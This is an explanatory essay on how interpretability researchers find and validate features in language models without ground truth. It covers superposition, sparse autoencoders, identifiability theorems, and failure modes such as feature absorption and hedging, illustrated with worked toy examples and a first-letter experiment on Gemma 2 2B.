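# Identifying features in language models without ground truth, and how candidate feature bases are validated

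## What a feature is and what there is to check it against

A language model turns each token, a word or a piece of one, into a long list of numbers and revises that list many times before it predicts the next token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for, often by looking for features, which are properties of the input that a model represents internally, for instance that a passage is in French or that it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Several methods now produce candidate features, sometimes millions at a time. But researchers cannot simply compare these candidates with the right answer, because they have no ground truth, meaning an independent record of which features a given model contains and when each is active.

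### Activations and neurons

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For every token the model carries a vector of d numbers, usually some thousands, up through the stack. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that the parts of each layer read from and add to. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. So

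vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output,

and the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added so far. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token, whether in the residual stream or at the output of one component.

The obvious unit to interpret is a single coordinate of an activation, which researchers usually call a neuron. If each neuron tracked one property, such as French or bridges, we could interpret a model one neuron at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons do map cleanly onto one property, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things with no evident connection.

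Single coordinates of the residual stream should mean little, because nothing in the model's behaviour favours one set of axes. If we multiply everything the layers write into the stream by an invertible matrix M, and everything they read out of it by the inverse of M, every coordinate changes but the model behaves exactly as before, setting aside the normalisation steps. Inside an MLP, the axes are special because a non-linear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each coordinate separately. Even with these special axes, many MLP neurons do not line up with single features.

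### More directions than dimensions

The usual response is to look for directions instead of coordinates. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ + error

Here x is the activation, each fⱼ is a fixed direction, and aⱼ is the strength of feature j on this token. For most features, this strength is zero on most tokens. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so sarcasm could have a direction even though whether a sentence is sarcastic is a very complicated function of its words.

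Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. It cites work against the strong form showing that the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions, in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. This evidence is not decisive, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that such shapes can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. Many examples support the weak form, but hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature definition and dataset. The equation above is therefore a working assumption, and a test that relies on it cannot also confirm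 it.

The number of features m may be larger than the number of dimensions d. This is superposition, and a plane is enough to show how it works. Draw three arrows of length one from the origin, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the activation with a feature's direction gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If f₁ alone is present at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns them into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If f₁ and f₂ are both present at strength 1, the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the overlap halves the reading for each. If all three are present at strength 1, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no feature were present. The scheme therefore works only if the features seldom occur together.

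The same three arrows also show why neurons can be polysemantic. The first coordinate changes with all three features and the second with f₂ and f₃, so neither coordinate corresponds to a single property.

At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular in a d-dimensional space, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d, so a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that represent features along nearly perpendicular directions. It is less certain that large language models do this. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

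### Sparse autoencoders and other candidates

If superposition holds, a researcher has to infer both the directions and the strengths from the activations alone. Even with the directions in hand there can be too many answers. In the plane above, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, so the point (1, 0) equals f₁, but it also equals 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃. A preference for few active features settles the matter in favour of f₁. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds this preference into a small network that has to learn the directions as well. It has an encoder and a decoder:

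z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction, the SAE's suggestion for one of the fⱼ. A latent is a candidate feature and not yet a confirmed one. The experimenter fixes the number of latents in advance, normally at several times d. Training then adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over a great many activations:

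‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises active latents, and λ sets their relative weight. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of non-zero latents, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the sum of the latents' sizes instead. The network could reduce this sum without using fewer latents by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns of D, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also grows with the size of each latent, so the SAE tends to understate the strength of features that are plainly present. Among the variants below, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this.

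| Variant | How it works |
|---|---|
| ReLU | The original form above, with the penalty on the sum of the latents |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, k per token on average, so that one token may use more than another |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero |
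| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries, each of which must rebuild the activation by itself, so that the smallest has to hold general features |

Researchers usually describe a trained SAE by two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

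A poor dictionary can still have good L0 and explained variance. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench* that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would only need a separate latent for every activation, and a reader would learn nothing about the model from it.

SAE latents are one example of a feature basis, or dictionary, which is a proposed set of directions from which to build activations. Neurons are another, with the coordinate axes as directions. Principal component analysis gives perpendicular directions in order of how much variance each captures, but it can give at most d of them, so it can't give each superposed feature its own direction. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, so its latents describe what the layer does, whereas an SAE's latents describe what an activation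 contains.

To find a labelled direction, a researcher collects texts with and without some property and either takes the difference between their average activations or trains a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labels to read the property from activations or latents. These supervised methods find only what someone thought to label. The word "direction" is also ambiguous, because the direction that best detects a property need not be the one that best produces it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that probe weights and steering vectors (directions added to an activation to change behaviour) are both lists of d numbers but change differently under a change of coordinates. If the change turns an activation x into Mx, a steering vector f becomes Mf, whereas probe weights w must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of M to give the same readings.

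All of these are proposals. Neurons and a full set of principal components both reconstruct every activation exactly, but nobody takes this as proof that either matches what the model represents. The literature's vocabulary tends to obscure this point. Templeton and colleagues call the units of their SAE "features" from the outset, and *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines a feature as any single number in a layer's output or an SAE's latent vector, whether or not it means anything. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) trace much of the confusion to a distinction philosophers draw between the vehicle of a representation, here a component or direction inside the network, and its content, which is what it stands for in the world. An SAE supplies only vehicles, so their content has to be determined by other means.

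### What "the true features" could mean

Suppose that somebody offered to hand over the true features of a model. It is not obvious what would be on the list.

The ground truth might contain the factors that generated the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a neighbouring field, causal representation learning, which studies when one can recover hidden variables c from observations x, assuming that x = g(c) for some process g. With synthetic data, the experimenter knows c, but a trained model may still discard or regroup these factors. For example, a film reviewer's mood and deadline may have shaped a review, but a model trained on that review may represent neither.

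Or the list might contain the variables that the model's computation uses, in the sense that changing one would change the output accordingly. Barez and colleagues define a feature this way, requiring it to be causally relevant to the expression of its concept as well as predictive of it.

Features could also be defined as the concepts that people recognise. Elhage and colleagues rejected this definition because a network that predicts how proteins fold may well rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. They preferred to define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular, and it is little help in checking candidate features of the network being studied.

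The game of Othello shows how these lists can differ. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and co-workers on a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. A person looking at the board sees black and white discs, but linear probes trained to read those colours from the model's activations were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The two descriptions are equivalent for anyone who knows whose turn it is, and the rules of the game can be stated in either, so the process that generated the data gives no reason to prefer one. Yet "mine" and "yours" fit the activations much better. Scoring a dictionary against black and white would therefore have marked down directions that pass a check against "mine" and "yours".

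The 99% figure also doesn't show that the model uses the distinction in its computation. Joshi and colleagues cite the case of BERT, an older language model, from whose activations a linear probe can predict parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy. To test whether BERT uses such properties, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that the probes exploit and measured the effect on BERT's predictions. Across the properties they tried, a probe's accuracy was not correlated with how much the model depended on the property. Part of speech is a concept that people recognise and that a probe can read from BERT's activations, but the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how much BERT uses it.

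*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the view that all neural systems, given sufficient scale, arrive at the same concepts. If so, the gap between human concepts and a model's own would close as models grow. The paper also notes evidence that people and machines do not necessarily share concepts now. Barez and colleagues find the support for shared internal representations across models comparatively weak, since it rests mostly on similarity measures that recent work has found fragile. Until there is better evidence that the three lists converge, a dictionary that passes a test against one of them cannot be assumed to pass against the others.

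Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists describe an animal as organs or as cells without asking which description is the real one, and a network may likewise have several descriptions, each suited to a different purpose. If so, searching for one complete list of features would be a mistake. Williams and colleagues still require a decomposition to support prediction and intervention, and some dictionaries will do that better than others.

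An image classifier's accuracy is the share of its guesses that match labels people have given the images. Scoring a feature dictionary the same way would require knowing the true feature directions and the strength of each on every token. One could then pair each learned direction with the nearest true one and count the misses. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that an experimenter can have all this for a toy model, having chosen its features, but not for a real language model. Karvonen and colleagues say this lack of ground truth is why researchers train SAEs for sparsity and accurate reconstruction, which they can measure without it.

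## Why sparse reconstruction does not single out one dictionary

Accurate reconstruction on its own rules out very little. Leave aside the constant c, so that an SAE rebuilds an activation as Dz, where z is the list of latent strengths, or code. For any invertible matrix M of the right size,

Dz = (DM)(M⁻¹z)

The new dictionary DM has different directions, each a mixture of the old ones, and the new code M⁻¹z has different strengths, but the reconstruction is the same on every token. There are infinitely many invertible matrices M, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct equally well.

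Sparsity breaks most of these ties. Suppose two features point along the axes of a plane. One dictionary contains those two directions, and another contains the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, with negative strengths allowed in both. An activation that contains only the first feature is (1, 0). The original pair reconstructs it with one direction at strength 1, while the rotated pair uses both directions at size 0.71, a total of 1.41. An activation that contains both features is (1, 1). The original pair reconstructs it with a total strength of 2, while the rotated pair uses one direction at strength 1.41. If a share q of activations contain both features and the rest contain one, the average penalty is 1 + q for the original pair and 1.41 for the rotated pair. The true directions therefore have the lower average penalty only if the features occur together in less than about 41% of activations.

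Some dictionaries fit equally well whatever the data. We can reorder the latents, flip a direction along with the sign of its strength, or lengthen a direction and shrink its strength to match, all without changing the reconstruction. Fixing the length of each direction prevents rescaling, and a ReLU prevents sign flips. Reordering is still possible, but it is harmless because it only changes how the latents are numbered.

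### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose we already have the dictionary and want only the code. Let μ, the coherence, be the largest cosine between two different members, ignoring sign. If two different codes with at most k active members each produce the same activation, their difference w satisfies Dw = 0 and has at most 2k non-zero entries. Call the largest of these w₁ and the matching direction d₁. The other contributions, at most 2k − 1 of them, have to cancel w₁d₁. Measured along d₁, each has size at most μ|w₁|, so they can cancel it only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1. A code with k active members is therefore unique, in the sense that no other code as sparse gives the same activation, if

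k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

A dictionary with more members than dimensions cannot have a coherence of zero. The Welch bound gives the lowest possible value for m directions in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the minimum coherence is about 0.035, so the limit on k is 14.7. The guarantee therefore covers at most 14 active features, even for the best possible dictionary of that size. At a coherence of 0.15, it covers at most 3. These figures come from the two formulas, not from measurements of any model.

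SAEs usually operate well outside this range. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 40 active latents on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They also cite evidence that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. Such a pair raises the coherence to nearly 1, so the guarantee covers at most one active latent.

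The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Coherence depends only on the closest of about 134 million pairs, and the derivation assumes that all the overlaps combine in the worst possible way. The three arrows at 120 degrees have a coherence of 0.5, so the bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active arrow. But if strengths cannot be negative, codes with two active arrows are also unique. The arrows divide the plane into three sectors, and each point inside a sector has exactly one such code, built from the two arrows on the sector's borders.

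Average-case results allow a larger k because they require the right code for most sets of active members, not every set. If the active sets are random and the directions well spread, k can grow almost in proportion to d, up to a logarithmic factor. For a dictionary much larger than d, the coherence bound never rises much above half the square root of d. Nelson and colleagues also generated activations from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. For a dictionary of that size, the coherence bound can guarantee the right code for at most 15 active members, yet separately trained copies of their best SAE had almost identical dictionaries, with a mean cosine of 0.999 between matched directions.

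### Unknown dictionaries

Interpretability researchers have to learn the dictionary too, and the best-known classical theorems for that problem cover a narrower case. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) assumes exactly as many directions as dimensions, d, and no error term. It also assumes that each feature is active independently with the same small probability, at a random strength that is as likely to be negative as positive. Under these assumptions, a constant multiple of d log d activations is enough to ensure, with high probability, that any other dictionary that reconstructs them with codes at least as sparse differs only in the order and scale of its directions.

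The proof follows one feature's strengths across all the activations. A mixture of two features is non-zero almost everywhere that either feature is active. Since independent features are mostly active at different times, the mixture has many more non-zero entries than either feature alone, so the sparsest candidates are the unmixed features. Earlier uniqueness results required k + 1 activations for every possible set of k active features, which is more than 10⁶⁸ activations for 768 directions with 40 active.

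*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) studies the penalty that standard SAEs use, the sum of the absolute values of the strengths, while requiring exact reconstruction. Its guarantee is also for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. If the directions are close enough to perpendicular, then with on the order of d log d activations the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum, meaning that no small change lowers the penalty. Roughly, if each feature is active with probability p, each direction's squared cosines with all the others must sum to less than (1 − p)², so features that are active more often need directions that overlap less.

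A local minimum may not be the lowest point. Gribonval and Schnass found no spurious local minima in a two-dimensional example but left the general case open. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, the case that superposition requires.

These theorems do not rule out three separate failures. Several dictionaries may score equally well, the best-scoring dictionary may not be the true one, or training may never reach the best score. A better optimiser helps if training stops too early, but not if the wrong dictionary scores best.

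### Several dictionaries with the same score

Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well with equally few active latents. For example, if two features always occur together in varying proportions, their activations fill a wedge in the plane between the two feature directions. Any two directions in that plane that form a wedge containing this one can reconstruct the activations exactly, with at most two latents active at a time.

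In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result for SAEs, transcoders and related methods. They assume that activations are exact, non-negative sums of n true features, and they approximate the loss by counting only inputs on which a single feature is active. This approximate loss is zero whenever the network maps each true direction to its correct output. When there are more latents than features, many encoder-decoder pairs do this. In a demonstration with four planted features, the loss was close to zero even though the learned directions did not align with the true ones.

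This theorem has two limitations. First, its loss measures only reconstruction, and the activation function enforces sparsity. A solution that uses two latents for every feature therefore counts as perfect if the activation function lets both through, whereas an explicit sparsity penalty might rule it out. Second, the theorem relies on an approximation whose error bound is informative only when most inputs contain no features. Tang and colleagues bound the error by n²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared error on any input and S is the lowest probability with which any feature is absent. If every feature is active with probability 1/n, one feature is active on average and the bound equals C, which is already the largest possible error.

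Even when the dictionary is fixed, the codes may not be uniquely determined. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries for which, given any continuous sparse encoder, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. They therefore define an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. Researchers can estimate this on a real model without ground truth by training the SAE more than once. However, two runs can agree on the wrong dictionary. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two runs disagree, they cannot both have found the true mechanism. That inference does not hold if a network can have several valid decompositions, as Williams and colleagues think it may.

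Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which two runs must nearly agree:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with little error.
- For the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, the directions are close to perpendicular, so that the length of Dz stays close to the length of z. The three arrows fail this test because they add up to zero.
- Active latents take a sufficiently wide range of strengths.
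- Latents occur in varied combinations. In particular, for every latent there must be pairs of inputs that have that latent in common and no other.

The requirement that latents occur in varied combinations excludes two latents that always occur together. It also excludes a labrador latent that is active only when a dog latent is, because any two inputs that activate the labrador latent also share the dog latent.

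### A best score for the wrong dictionary

Nested concepts, such as dog and labrador, cause problems for the loss itself. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any dictionary minimising the standard SAE loss must satisfy, assuming the encoder always finds the best code. The derivation makes no assumption about how the data arose.

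For two latents whose directions are at an angle θ, take every input on which latent 1 is off and compute

r = z₂ / (average of z₂) − 1

At an optimum, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of r. Suppose that while latent 1 is off, z₂ is sometimes zero and sometimes at least twice its average. Then r covers the range from −1 to 1, so any angle satisfies this condition. Independent sparse features usually behave like this. But if latent 1 tracks dogs and latent 2 tracks labradors, latent 2 is always off when latent 1 is off. Then r is always −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two directions must be identical.

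A model could therefore represent dogs and labradors along two distinct directions even though a dictionary with a latent for each would not minimise the loss. Trained SAEs often remove the overlap through absorption, in which the general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents, but did find violations when running the same SAE on French, German and code, which differ from its training text. An SAE close to its optimum should satisfy the condition on its training data whether or not the model represents hierarchies, so the absence of pairs like dog and labrador from its dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks them.

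Extra latents can also make the true dictionary suboptimal. In the plane above, the activation (1, 1) had a sparsity penalty of 2 with the true directions and 1.41 with a single direction pointing at it. A wide enough SAE can keep the true directions for features that occur alone and add a new one for each combination. Dorrell shows that, in the limit, a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation, which Karvonen and colleagues warned about, reaches the lowest possible loss. Activations on the same ray from the constant c can share a latent. No practical SAE is that wide, but the result explains why widening a dictionary does not necessarily bring it closer to a fixed list of features.

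The choice of coordinates also matters. Suppose we replace every activation x with Tx, where T is an invertible matrix. The dictionary TD then reconstructs Tx exactly, with the same codes, whenever D reconstructs x exactly. When the reconstruction is not exact, squared error weights directions differently in the two coordinate systems.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, measured the effect with 16 planted directions in eight dimensions, two active at a time. They stretched the axes by unequal factors, the largest 100 times the smallest, and trained SAEs on the stretched and unstretched data. Each version of the data can be converted exactly into the other. When they planted the sparse features before stretching, the mean cosine between learned and true directions was 0.50 on the stretched data and 0.84 after they undid the stretch. When they planted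 the features directly in the output coordinates, removing the same factors lowered the mean cosine from 0.84 to 0.48. Changing the coordinates affects the course of training as well as the loss, so the loss may not account for all of the difference.

Nobody knows which coordinates are the right ones for a language model. An invertible change to the residual stream's coordinates can leave the model's behaviour the same, so an SAE's dictionary may depend on a choice of coordinates that the model's behaviour does not determine.

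### Training that misses the best score

Even if the true dictionary had the lowest loss, training might not find it. Tang and colleagues show that their approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. This means that, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same set of features, the loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. A convex loss has no local minimum above its lowest value. This is not guaranteed when the encoder and decoder change together.

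Tang and colleagues' smallest example has two features along the axes of a plane and two latents. One latent responds to both features and the other never responds. The decoder's best output for either feature is the average, (0.5, 0.5), which gives a total loss of 1 where 0 is possible. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss while the pattern of responses stays the same. They prove that such points, called partial minima, exist for every achievable pattern of responses in which some latent responds to more than one feature.

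A partial minimum need not be a local minimum, because changing both parts together might still lower the loss. The theorem shows where training can stall but not how often it does. Tang and colleagues reached a lower final loss on Llama 3.1 8B by resetting inactive latents during training, which fits the idea that those latents had been stuck. The lower loss does not show that the resulting features were closer to the model's own.

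The encoder can also be an obstacle. For the three arrows, the correct strength of f₁ follows one linear formula in the sector between f₁ and f₂ and another between f₁ and f₃, and one set of weights followed by a ReLU cannot compute both. Nelson and colleagues replaced the usual encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. On their synthetic data with random directions, the squared error fell from 0.318 to 0.001. The error also fell on Pythia-160M, but separate runs agreed less than with the usual encoder, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to optimisation difficulties.

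A unique answer may also be hard to compute. Spielman and colleagues proved uniqueness for numbers of active features up to a fixed fraction of d, but their proof that an efficient algorithm finds the answer covers only up to about the square root of d. For 768 dimensions, that is about 28 active features, ignoring constants.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

The recovery theorems need conditions that researchers can check only in part.

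| Assumption | Used by | Status in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are exact sums of feature directions | Spielman and colleagues; Gribonval and Schnass; Tang and colleagues | Unproven. SAEs leave errors, but these could come from the SAE or from the model |
| There are no more features than dimensions | Spielman and colleagues; main theorem of Gribonval and Schnass | Broken if the model uses superposition |
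| Features are active independently | Spielman and colleagues; main theorem of Gribonval and Schnass | Broken if the model represents related properties, such as dogs and labradors |
| Most inputs contain at most one feature | Tang and colleagues | Broken if one token's activation carries, for instance, both its language and its part of speech |
| Coherence is low | The bound for a known dictionary | Unknown for the model's own features, and broken by SAEs with nearly opposite directions |
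| Reconstruction is nearly perfect | Nelson and colleagues | Not met on Pythia-160M, where squared error was 0.148 to 0.179 on activations scaled to length one |
| There are enough activations | All results on unknown dictionaries | Probably met for results that need d log d samples. Nelson and colleagues used 512 million tokens, and d log d is about 5,100 for 768 dimensions |

Some conditions conflict with large-scale superposition. Dorrell describes a theorem by Cui and colleagues that guarantees recovery of extremely sparse features if no two of their directions have a positive dot product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so 768 dimensions allow only 1,536, far fewer than 16,384. Dorrell's own conditions need none of the table's assumptions about how activations arise. But they are only necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, so a dictionary can meet them without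 being optimal or true.

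## When the training objective prefers the wrong features

When one feature is nested inside another, as "dog" is inside "animal", a dictionary with a latent for each may not minimise the loss. Another dictionary can have a lower loss even when both reconstruct every activation exactly, as a small example shows. Let A ("animal") and D ("dog") be perpendicular unit vectors. Half of all inputs mention an animal, half of those animals are dogs, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is active. The activation is therefore zero on half of the inputs, A on a quarter and A + D on the remaining quarter.

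One dictionary contains A and D. The other contains A and the sum A + D, shortened to length one.

| Input | Share of inputs | Code with A and D | Code with A and the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 1/2 | Nothing active | Nothing active |
| Animal, not a dog | 1/4 | A at 1 | A at 1 |
| Dog | 1/4 | A at 1, D at 1 | Sum at 1.41 |
| **Mean L0** | | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **Mean sum of strengths** | | 0.75 | 0.60 |

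The second dictionary uses one fewer latent on every dog. Its L1 penalty (the usual penalty on the sum of latent strengths) is also lower, so it has the lower loss for any positive λ. But its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs, which is called absorption.

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this code. The animal latent takes the dot product of the activation with A − D, which is 0 on dogs and 1 on other animals. Its decoder direction is still exactly A, so the cosine between that direction and the true one is 1, even though the latent is inactive on half of all animals.

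*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, later published at NeurIPS) named this failure absorption and proved that it can develop gradually during training. In the proof, the dog latent's decoder direction is D + δA, and the animal latent's strength on dogs is reduced to 1 − δ. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, while the sum of strengths on a dog falls steadily from 2 to 1. The proof lets the decoder direction grow longer as δ rises. If we fix its length at one, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41. This decrease is smaller, but the loss still falls until absorption is complete.

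They also trained SAEs on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, with its overall frequency unchanged, the more general feature's latent did not activate whenever the specific feature was present. The SAE still recovered the two features that remained independent.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent sometimes activated alongside the specific feature's latent, but only at about 0.22 when the general feature had strength 1. When 5% of the specific feature's occurrences came without the general feature, the general feature's latent activated at 0.67 on an input containing both features.

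Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in BatchTopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty and instead limit the number of active latents. Their test allowed an average of 2 active latents per input. With the frequencies they chose, the true code needs an average of 2.14 and the absorbed code 1.90, so the true dictionary could not have reconstructed everything within the limit. The test therefore does not show whether absorption would occur under a looser limit.

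*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one latent for a shared parent replaces separate latents for its children. Suppose k children are active, each contributes a component of size α, and every active latent adds λ to the loss. Separate latents then add kλ in total, while a single shared latent adds λ plus a squared error of kα². The shared latent gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1), which is the threshold in *HiPACE*. The animal example has no such threshold, because absorption there does not increase the error.

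### The first-letter experiment

These results show that nested features and a preference for sparsity are sufficient for absorption. They don't establish that absorption occurs in language models, because a toy model contains only the structure its designer put there. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) summarises several toy studies as finding that SAEs recover features under favourable conditions and fail in specific ways when the features form a hierarchy. Whether a real model's features form such a hierarchy is a separate empirical question.

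Chanin and colleagues investigated this with a spelling task. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a few words paired with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the new word's token. The correct labels are known, and the features should be nested, because any token for "short" also starts with S.

As a reference, they trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. For each letter, they then picked the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. At low L0, the latents tended to be right when active but to miss many words.

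One SAE on layer 3 had a latent that looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines how often a detector is right when active with how many cases it catches). It did not activate on "short", but a latent for variants of that word did. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

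Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced Gemma's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe. Gemma was therefore using that part to spell "short", even though the latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S" was off.

To measure how often this happens, they followed four steps:

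1. Find the main latents for each letter. There may be several, for instance one for capital L and one for small l, so they added a latent whenever it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer on those words, using a gradient-based approximation to setting it to zero.
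4. Count a case as absorption if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0, measured in the model's raw output scores.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues applied this to the published Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained ReLU SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. They found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested. On Gemma, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. A later paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents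 and an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

The original measure probably undercounts absorption, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point the model has copied the spelling information to another token. Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure in SAEBench to cover partial and shared absorption. Their version also measures each latent's contribution to the probe's reading instead of intervening on the model, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. Rates from the two versions are not directly comparable, and the newer version does not test whether the model uses the absorbing latent.

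First letters are an unusual case because the labels are certain and each general property covers a great many specific words. The experiment shows that absorption happens in language-model SAEs, but the rates it found may not hold for latents that represent other properties. It also shows why examples of a latent's strongest activations are poor evidence of what the latent represents, since a reader who looked only at words that activate the S latent would never see "short".

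### Dictionaries that are too narrow

One might try to avoid absorption by using fewer latents, so that "short" or "dog" has none of its own. Squared error then causes a different problem. Take the animal example again, with a single latent whose direction lies at an angle φ from A towards D. If the latent takes the best possible strength on every input, the average squared error is

¼ sin²φ + ¼(1 − sin 2φ)

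The first term comes from animals other than dogs and the second from dogs. A pure animal latent has φ = 0 and an error of 0.25. The error is smallest when tan 2φ = 2, which puts φ at about 32 degrees and the error at 0.095. The single latent with the lowest error therefore has a cosine of 0.85 with "animal" and 0.53 with "dog". It is active on the same inputs as a pure animal latent would be, so a limit on L0 does not penalize the mixture.

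Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. In their one-latent experiment, the specific feature occurred on a fifth of the inputs that contained the general one. The trained latent's cosine with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the general feature, close to the ratio of 0.24 that the calculation above gives with their frequencies.

Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but not nested. When two features were more likely to occur together, an SAE with one latent mixed them unless the sparsity penalty was high. When they tended to occur apart, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a higher penalty did not help. An SAE with two latents recovered both features in each case. Nested features are harder to recover because adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

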